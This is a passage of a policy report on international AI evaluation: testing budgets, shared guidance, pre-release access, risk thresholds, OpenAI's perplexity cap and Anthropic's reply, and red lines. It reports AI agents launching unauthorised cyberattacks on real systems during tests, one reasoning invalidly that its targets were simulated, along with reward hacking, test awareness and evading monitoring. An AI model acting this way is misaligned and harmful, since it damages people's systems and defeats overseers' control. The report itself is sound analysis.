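Human markers in the exercise also disagreed with each other over whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Better software will not settle that question, and markers in countries with different privacy laws might reasonably give different answers.

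### Cheap tests understate what a model can do

Testing an AI agent costs money for every token, or fragment of a word, that the model reads or writes. In the hacking part of the agent exercise, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. When they doubled the cap, the two models solved almost no extra tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. This suggests the cheaper test was good enough for those models, but the institutes warned that a low cap might hide the abilities of better ones.

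Better models arrived within a year. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attack, and the results kept improving up to that limit, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In May 2026 the institute acknowledged that its standard cap of 2.5 million tokens, which it kept so it could compare models, understated what they could do.

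The difference was even greater in December. UK AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate weaknesses, and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Half of its runs used more than 73 million tokens, and the median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A cap of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped the median run about 3 percent of the way through, and a tester would have recorded a failure.

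Running too few attempts has a similar effect. If Mythos Preview's true success rate in the April test was 3 in 10, a tester who made only three attempts would see no successes about a third of the time. An institute with a small budget may conclude in good faith that a model is safe even though a better-funded one has seen it take over a network.

Even Zero Energy probably did not reach the limit. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI considers its results a minimum. Better software around the model or a human helper might have improved them. But the test also made the model look stronger in some ways, because the network had no human defenders and a fault in its router gave the models an easier start than the institute intended. UK AISI published all of this, so a foreign institute can judge how far to trust the result.

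### What the members have agreed

By February 2026 the members had a list of eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance;
- check the results for faults, for example by reading the model's transcripts;
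- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- show how uncertain the results are and how far they apply outside the test;
- consider other languages and cultures.

The list is sensible but not very demanding. Two members could follow it and still score the same model nine points apart, as long as both explained their methods. The members left harder questions open, including what testers should keep secret and what to do first when money is short.

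In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published longer guidance, *Best Practice*. Following it would probably have caught the arithmetic problem. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to start with small trial runs, read the transcripts of failed attempts, keep full logs, and record the exact version of the model and the company that served it. Evaluators who use an AI judge should check it against human markers on a sample. Those who tune their prompts should use one set of questions for tuning and a separate set, typically 20 to 30 percent of the total, for the final score. Otherwise the prompts can fit the tuning questions so closely that the score overstates what the model can do.

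The guidance partly addresses the reading test. It recommends that all testers mark answers the same way, but lets them prompt models differently when they want to measure each model's best performance. This is reasonable because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform badly. However, it means two institutes can both follow the guidance and still get different results.

The document covers only automated tests that already exist. It excludes the tests that matter most for the gravest risks: tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. Members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They will have to work quickly. UK AISI estimated in May that models' ability on hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, and the members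 took about seven months after the San Diego meeting to produce guidance on the easier kind of test.

American officials have had more influence on this guidance than on the joint testing. The guidance builds on a NIST draft, and the agency noted in February that the members' consensus reflected much of CAISI's work. US officials might well prefer this arrangement, since a country that writes the method has some say over every test that uses it without having to lend staff to each one.

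Individual members have taken up the open questions. The French institute advises evaluators with little money to begin with light tests and look deeper only if they find a signal. This is practical, but the British results show that a light test may find no signal in a model that succeeds when it has more time.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which sets out the Canadian institute's approach to secrecy, recommends openness by default. Evaluators should publish the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the uncertainty, and any ties to the developer. They should withhold questions with dangerous content, working methods for breaking safeguards, and enough of the test that developers cannot train on it. The public should get the general findings, developers should get the details they need to repair a model, and trusted governments, including network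 members, can receive sensitive material under controls.

The Canadian proposal depends on governments trusting each other enough to use the middle channel. In the pilot, the institutes found the fault in the arithmetic test because they could read each other's code and logs. Rivals who would not exchange logs could have argued about the 6.5-point difference for years, each suspecting the other of hiding something.

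### Who gets to test a new model

An institute can warn the public about a model before its release only if the developer gives it early access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the American government has agreements for early testing with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. UK AISI's access to American models is also voluntary, but it depends on foreign companies and, increasingly, on a foreign government.

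| Model, 2026 | Did UK AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Yes, a minister told the House of Lords |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, around the same time | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Reportedly not, at the White House's request |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Yes, according to OpenAI |

According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Mythos 5.1 was the first major model that a developer had withheld from the institute before launch, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic later explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The company had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way in July, after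 the US government withdrew its June export order.

British ministers avoided criticising Anthropic. A government spokesperson told IT Pro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that the institute still worked closely with the company and had just tested GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote to a parliamentary committee that it could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". His point was fair, but he was also conceding that the institute would not see everything.

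Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior American official as saying this had been policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If the official is right, either American testers had finished with GPT-6 Astra before the British received it, or the policy had exceptions.

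The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The episode lasted only a few weeks, but the request and its reversal both became public through press reports. If a minister's lobbying can reverse an informal decision, Washington could also make the same request again without notice.

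The European Union waited longer. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks and about three months after the model's release. By then, Anthropic had replaced it with Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use. Any warning from ENISA about Mythos 5 would have concerned an outdated model that criminals could not easily access.

### The case for keeping testers out

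The American official's reason was that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A new model may find unknown flaws in software, and whoever has the model first can repair or exploit them. Each additional tester also adds a risk that the model, or an attack method it discovered, could leak. A short American head start does an ally little harm if the ally still gets access before release. But in late September the companies released their new models while the British were apparently still waiting.

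Some analysts expect the restrictions to return. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a British think tank, argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". To US officials, a foreign institute seeking early access to every American model can seem to be trying to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a worrying precedent and noted that the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, shutting out the British institute also harms Americans, because it may find dangers that CAISI would miss.

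Outside testing can also cause harm directly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during one of UK AISI's own hacking tests in July 2026. In later simulations, the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were part of the test. It also attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would hurt real people. There is no sign that this accident influenced Anthropic's decision in September, but a company could reasonably ask a tester for stricter precautions after such an event. The institute has since taken some precautions. When it tested GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour before release, a second AI model simulated every computer the agent accessed, so nothing the agent did could affect the outside world. The institute also had OpenAI's hacking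 filters switched off, which ordinary users cannot do, and found that the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors had.

The most developed proposal for managing these dangers comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts from companies, governments and testing organisations. They list seven things that can go wrong when a developer lets testers in:

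- somebody steals the model;
- somebody copies its abilities through distillation;
- somebody tampers with it;
- a method for breaking its safeguards gets out;
- a tester exposes secrets by accident;
- an intruder steals a tester's login details;
- a tester's access continues after the work has ended.

The framework then rates how severe each of these risks is under six kinds of access, which range from sending the model questions to working with its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. The ratings determine the precautions, which can be technical, procedural or contractual, and the framework assigns each one to the developer, the tester or both. Its guiding rule is that testers should receive only the access their test needs, and only for as long as they need it.

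A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot refuses criminal requests in Swahili only needs to send it questions. The main worry is distillation, which the developer can address by limiting and logging the requests. A tester who wants to examine how a model represents a plan to deceive may need to see inside it. The developer could then require the tester to work on the developer's own machines, under supervision, and remove access on a set date. Fitting the safeguards to each test is better than asking whether a tester is trustworthy in general, which is how governments tend to approach foreigners.

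Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, looked only at private testers, so their framework does not cover the problems raised by an allied government's testing. A government institute can offer security-cleared staff, but it may also share what it finds with its country's intelligence service. UK AISI, for instance, works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Courts can enforce a contract that forbids a private company to use what it learns, but the US government would have to rely on the UK government's word and on their long record of intelligence sharing.

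Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, thinks governments should stop relying on goodwill and make independent testing compulsory. That would work for models sold in Britain, although a company could respond by releasing them there later or not at all. It would not cover a model that the company gives only to American organisations. A narrower remedy would be a written agreement that American testers go first and that allied institutes then receive each model a fixed number of days before release. This would give the US government the head start it asked for in September, and Britain would no longer have to rely on press reports to find out whether it had lost its turn.

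## Could countries agree on shared risk thresholds?

Even if testers in London, San Francisco and Shanghai all got the same score for a new model, their governments would still have to decide whether the score was too high. A shared threshold, meaning a limit that several countries or companies apply in the same way, would settle that in advance. AI companies have written many limits for themselves since 2023. Governments have endorsed the idea of common limits but have not agreed on a figure.

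### Four kinds of limit

A risk threshold is a level of estimated harm, expressed as its likelihood and severity, that people judge unacceptable. Aviation authorities, for example, approve an airliner only if its maker can show that a catastrophic failure of any one system should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No government has adopted a figure like this for AI.

Capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards or a halt, are much more common than risk thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

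A red line is an AI behaviour or use that parties say must never be allowed. In 2024 Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This amounts to a red line against handing the decision to AI, although it was not a formal agreement, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

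Governments also use computing power as a rough stand-in for danger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

| Kind of limit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Concerns the harm itself | Nobody can measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened |
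| Capability threshold | Testers can check a model against it before release | The danger also depends on who would misuse the ability |
| Red line | A leader can state it in one sentence | People may disagree about what counts as crossing it |
| Limit on computing power | Developers can estimate the figure before training starts | Newer methods improve models with little extra computing |

Computing power used to be a better stand-in for a model's capability than it is now. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, and using more compute for it reliably produced a stronger model, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now make much of their progress after pretraining, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model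 practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that American, European, British and Chinese lawmakers were relying on scale just as companies turned to other methods.

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An official who still relied on that threshold would have missed most of the models a leading company released that year.

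### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and to publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Four more companies joined later. By late 2025 METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, was among them.

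The companies had promised thresholds for risk but mostly wrote thresholds for capability. A company can test what its model does, but it cannot observe how many people would use the model to plan an attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify dangerous abilities in advance and then look for them. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without it, and the testers measure how much more often those with the model succeed. Somebody still has to guess the yearly chance of a real attack from that difference in success rates.

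The EU wrote part of this process into law. In July 2025 it published a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must describe measurable tiers of risk, mostly in terms of what its models can do, and may go ahead with a model only if it considers the remaining risk acceptable and explains why. Most leading American developers signed, though Meta refused. But the code lets each company choose its own tiers, so two signatories can comply while accepting quite different amounts of risk.

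### Why a company finds it hard to keep a limit alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company built its first policy, in 2023, on "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, Anthropic would adopt stricter safeguards, whatever other developers did. In the February 2026 version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, some of the steps that Anthropic had promised to take by itself became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

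Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticizes the company for abandoning a promise to slow down or stop when it cannot show that the risk is under control. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes the exchange between Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

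Anthropic kept one promise to delay, which applies if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. OpenAI similarly reserved the right, in its April 2025 framework, to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under clauses like these, one reckless developer could release the others from their promises. This gives companies a good reason to want shared limits, which would let each keep its promises without falling behind.

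The thresholds also change often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth took effect in July. The May version rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A treaty that copied the April wording would have been out of date within a month, and many governments would have had to approve an update.

### Frameworks from China

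Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing company that advises on AI safety, published a joint framework in July 2025. It uses red lines to mark intolerable thresholds and yellow lines to give early warning. These lines divide models into three zones. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone with routine monitoring, while one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, developers should suspend its development, deployment or both.

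The laboratory then tested recent models and reported that none had crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the second version of its AI safety governance framework in September 2025. The framework is nonbinding and grades risk by factors such as how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. That approach suits a government that wants to regulate hospital chatbots as well as frontier models, but it doesn't set a test score at which a developer should stop.

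### One risk in four documents

Biological weapons should be the easiest subject to agree on, because almost every framework includes them and no government wants terrorists to have them. The table compares the limits on help for non-experts.

| Document | Who receives the help | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | The model can "significantly help" them make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
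| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Help that brings "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | "Malicious actors" | "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry", or increasing the impact of an attack |

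All four concern a model that would let many more people do what only a few can do now. The companies also acted on their limits at about the same time. Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT's agent in July, the same month the Shanghai laboratory reported its yellow-zone result.

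But the wordings match less well when a tester tries to apply them, because "counterfactual" help has to be measured against some baseline. OpenAI compares its model with the tools people had in 2021. Anthropic gives no date for its limit on known weapons, and for novel weapons it compares with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If a new model is no more helpful to a would-be attacker than several models already on sale, a tester who compares it with 2021 may still find a great deal of extra help. A tester who compares it with the present will find almost none, and could go on approving slightly better models for years.

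The companies' limits also describe different people: those with a "basic technical background" in Anthropic's, and those with few resources in Google DeepMind's. Both limits probably cover a biology graduate with no money. A well-funded group with no scientists fits Anthropic's description less clearly and may have too much money to fit Google DeepMind's.

They also differ on how much harm is too much. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's separate limit on novel weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions. A new pathogen that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's general definition but fall far short of the harm described in Anthropic's limit.

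The EU's wording covers accidents as well as attacks, but it only identifies a type of risk and leaves signatories to decide how much of it to accept. Crossing the Shanghai framework's red line requires a suspension, while crossing Anthropic's limit on known weapons requires safeguards that the company already has in place. If Chinese and American negotiators agreed that both countries should "respect biological red lines", they could be promising different things.

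### Two teams and one limit

Even if countries worded their thresholds identically, they could still disagree about the risk estimates. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that several countries agree to forbid the release of any model that would create more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. They also agree that about 100 groups a year would attempt such an attack with the model's help. Two teams of experts then estimate the chance that a given attempt succeeds.

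| Estimate | Chance per attempt | Attempts per year | Yearly chance of an attack | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic team | 5 in 10 million | 100 | 1 in 20,000 | Release |
| Cautious team | 5 in a million | 100 | 1 in 2,000 | Forbid |
| Optimistic team, more attempts | 5 in 10 million | 300 | About 1 in 6,700 | Forbid |

Both teams accept the limit and do the sum correctly. They reach opposite decisions because their estimates differ by a factor of ten, and the limit falls between them. A gap that large can easily come from small disagreements. Suppose an attacker has to get through four steps, such as obtaining a pathogen, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. If the cautious team thinks each step is about 1.8 times as likely as the optimistic team does, its overall estimate will be about ten times higher, because 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 is a little over ten.

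Ten years without an attack would not show which team was right, because the chance of that is 99.95 percent if the optimistic team is correct and 99.5 percent if the cautious team is.

Tests of the model would narrow the gap a little. A trial with novices might show which team had overestimated the chance of growing the pathogen. But testers already get different scores for the same model just by using different settings, and no ethical trial can cover the final step.

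The limit also doesn't specify whether it applies to each model or to all models combined. If ten companies each release a model with a risk of 1 in 20,000, and each model attracts its own 100 attempts, the total risk is about 1 in 2,000. That is the risk the cautious team wanted to forbid, even though every company has obeyed the limit.

Governments would therefore gain more from agreeing on how to handle rival estimates than from agreeing on the limit. They could average the two teams' figures, which in this example would forbid the release, or always act on the most cautious estimate from a qualified expert. The second rule is safer, but countries would dispute who is qualified, because a country that wanted to hold back a foreign model would need only one pessimistic expert.

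Anthropic has come to a similar view. It now says that a developer should make "a strong argument" for safety, and admits that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It wants outside bodies to judge the arguments and countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. Its own experience supports this view. In February 2026 it reported that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

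### Who decides, and who would lose

In the illustrative example, countries agreed on a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, or about a 1 percent chance over a century. American nuclear regulators use the same figure as a benchmark for how often a reactor's core may be damaged. But a damaged core may not kill anyone, and the people who live near a reactor usually get electricity from it. An epidemic that began with an American or Chinese model could kill people in countries that had gained little from AI and had no say over the limit. A poor country might reasonably accept more risk because it badly needs medical AI, or less because its hospitals could not cope with an epidemic.

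For now, company executives usually decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. At Anthropic, the final decision belongs to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees its responsible scaling policy. The company's board and a separate trust must also approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway.

Publishing a precise threshold can reveal sensitive information. A precise limit for biological weapons, for example, would show an attacker which steps matter. A government that proposed a limit on a very specific ability might also reveal that its own laboratories had seen a model with that ability. Anthropic allows itself to redact its published risk reports for reasons of public safety, trade secrets and national security. Countries could avoid this problem by publishing vague thresholds and keeping the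 details secret, but rivals would then have to trust that the secret details were the same for everyone.

Governments also fear that a limit would help their rivals. The leading country would reach a fixed limit first and have to wait while others caught up, so American officials may see a limit as favoring China. Chinese officials may fear that the United States would stop at a level it had already reached and then use the agreement to keep others below it. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see any pressure on its open-weight models in safety talks as a backdoor way of restraining its AI industry.

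The American fear may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the American companies closely. Chinese developers benefit from distillation, published ideas and methods that others have already shown to work, so they would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or methods would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer delays before release might even preserve it. These estimates depend on assumptions about how much China learns by following, which are hotly contested, as the distillation dispute shows.

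Countries that agree on a limit must also agree on what happens when somebody crosses it. Anthropic's thresholds mostly trigger safeguards, which help only if they stay on. In August 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's own risk report had disclosed an 11-month gap in its protections. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but foreign governments had no way to discover the gap themselves. A halt is a clearer response than a set of safeguards, but much more expensive. If the model's weights are already public, no remedy is left.

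### A number from OpenAI

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that does not require estimating the chance of an attack. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

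To measure perplexity, researchers take text that the model has never seen and go through it one token at a time. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and they record the probability, p, that it gave to the one that actually came next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Lower log-perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI found that its models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems at around 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

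*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* notes that researchers can predict fairly well how pretraining performance improves with scale, but have had much more trouble predicting specific abilities. A seemingly small improvement can therefore come with abilities that nobody foresaw, and a government could set a numerical limit without knowing which abilities it was forbidding.

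Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity "alongside other evaluations". Because stronger models have become harder to monitor, the test for passing the first limit should be whether people can still monitor the model.

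OpenAI presents this as a way to protect careful companies. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. But it has not proposed a number or said who would judge compliance. Perplexity's scale also has no mark for human ability, so someone would still have to decide how far above human ability a score of 0.70 is.

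Although OpenAI did not stress this, a perplexity test is well suited to international use because it can use ordinary text or code, whereas a test of biological weapons ability needs secret questions. Outsiders can also run it on open-weight models, including many Chinese ones, if the developer has published the base model (the version that comes out of pretraining).

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He thanked OpenAI, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called pretraining loss (the same thing as log-perplexity) an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit.

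He mainly objects that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with a capability score that Anthropic adapted from an Epoch AI index.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

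A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a cap just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the company's progress in that time.

A cap would not stop progress, because companies could still improve models by other methods, but it could slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best open models did overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If that held for closed models too, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a considerable slowdown. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would transfer neatly, because companies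 under a cap would put far more effort into the uncapped methods. OpenAI's pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a cap would probably slow progress more now than it would have in 2024.

Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the measure. Under a cap, a developer could cheat by making a strong model score badly, and it is easier to make a model look worse than better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one, and some changes to training could alter the score without any intention to cheat.

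Scores from honest companies are also hard to compare, because their models split text into different tokens. Microsoft could report that its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text only because OpenAI had given it the text and the two companies use the same tokens. Measuring the score per byte of text would remove much of this problem. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could build a common test set fairly easily. Finding a third party that the US and China would both accept is harder, especially since a developer who obtained the text in advance could train its model to do badly on it.

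Kaplan's remaining objection, as summarised in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), is that under a cap companies would try to get more from reinforcement learning, despite its own safety problems, and could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Reinforcement learning with badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase the score and ignore what people wanted. Anthropic's more heavily pretrained models have also done slightly better on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan warns that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates this comparison.

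Larsen and colleagues share the worry about unused methods, which they call an overhang. A company that keeps improving its training methods but isn't allowed to use them can leap forward when the limit loosens, and a thief could use the methods at once. They still favour the cap, arguing that almost every way of slowing AI leaves some overhang and that the delay is worthwhile unless the later leap does more harm than the delay did good. That seems right for companies that intend to obey the cap, but the argument is weaker for rival states, because each would have to wonder whether the other was secretly using its stockpiled methods.

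The objections rule out only a cap that relies on perplexity alone, which OpenAI did not propose. Perplexity would work better as an automatic trigger for closer testing when a model scores below a certain level, used alongside some measure of what the model can do after all its training.

Kaplan would combine general ability tests, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one. These measures track the danger more closely than perplexity does, but most would be harder to share with a rival. American companies are unlikely to let Chinese auditors work in their offices, and a foreign government could not easily tell whether a company had waited.

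*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei wants American law to require many of these safeguards and let a regulator ban the release of models that are too dangerous. American companies could then no longer use less careful domestic rivals as an excuse. The law would not bind Chinese companies, and Hindustan Times doubts that open-weight developers would accept a perplexity cap either.

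### The call for red lines

Campaigners for red lines want governments to act without waiting for a good measure. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. Their examples of what to prohibit included the use of AI in nuclear warfare and AI systems that copy themselves without human control.

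Governments have banned things on principle before. In 1995 they outlawed laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely, and both the United States and China joined the ban. Governments didn't have to estimate how many soldiers such lasers would blind each year. A simple prohibition is also easier for the public to understand than a perplexity score, and a leader who breaks a prohibition faces political consequences.

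American officials have rejected global rules for AI. Kratsios told the UN Security Council that same week that the United States opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Triolo had suggested that the American and Chinese governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and misuse by non-state groups. MacCarthy and Schonander want talks with China but think red lines are too ambitious for the early meetings. They would start with regular exchanges between technical experts about testing and safeguards, and leave red lines until the two sides have built some trust. They point to the Geneva meeting of May 2024, where American technical experts met Chinese political and foreign policy officials and the talks drifted into trade disputes.

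Their caution makes sense for a list as long as Triolo's, since some of its items would require each side to discuss its own spying. It is less convincing for a narrow promise such as the one about nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi made while their governments disagreed about much else. Waiting is also risky, because building trust may take longer than building the next generation of models.

A more basic difficulty is that some red lines concern decisions and others concern accidents. A government can keep a promise never to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, because it controls the launch. It cannot guarantee that no AI system will ever break into a foreign computer without permission. OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian computer in June 2026, though nobody had told it to. At most, a government could honestly promise to keep such break-ins rare. It would then have to say how rare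 and estimate whether a new model met that standard, which would bring back the disagreement between the optimistic and cautious teams.

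## What do unofficial dialogues and expert reports achieve?

Scientists from China and the West agreed on a list of AI red lines in March 2024, eighteen months before the Global Call. They had no mandate to negotiate, and their list bound nobody, including the companies some of them worked for. Largely the same group has since issued more joint statements and helped write three international reports. Governments now use some of the same terms and have adopted a few of the same proposals, though it is usually hard to show that they got them from the scientists.

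### From Oxford to Shanghai

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of senior computer scientists, governance scholars and a few people from companies. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, runs the series. The forum began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

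International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records four statements.

| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
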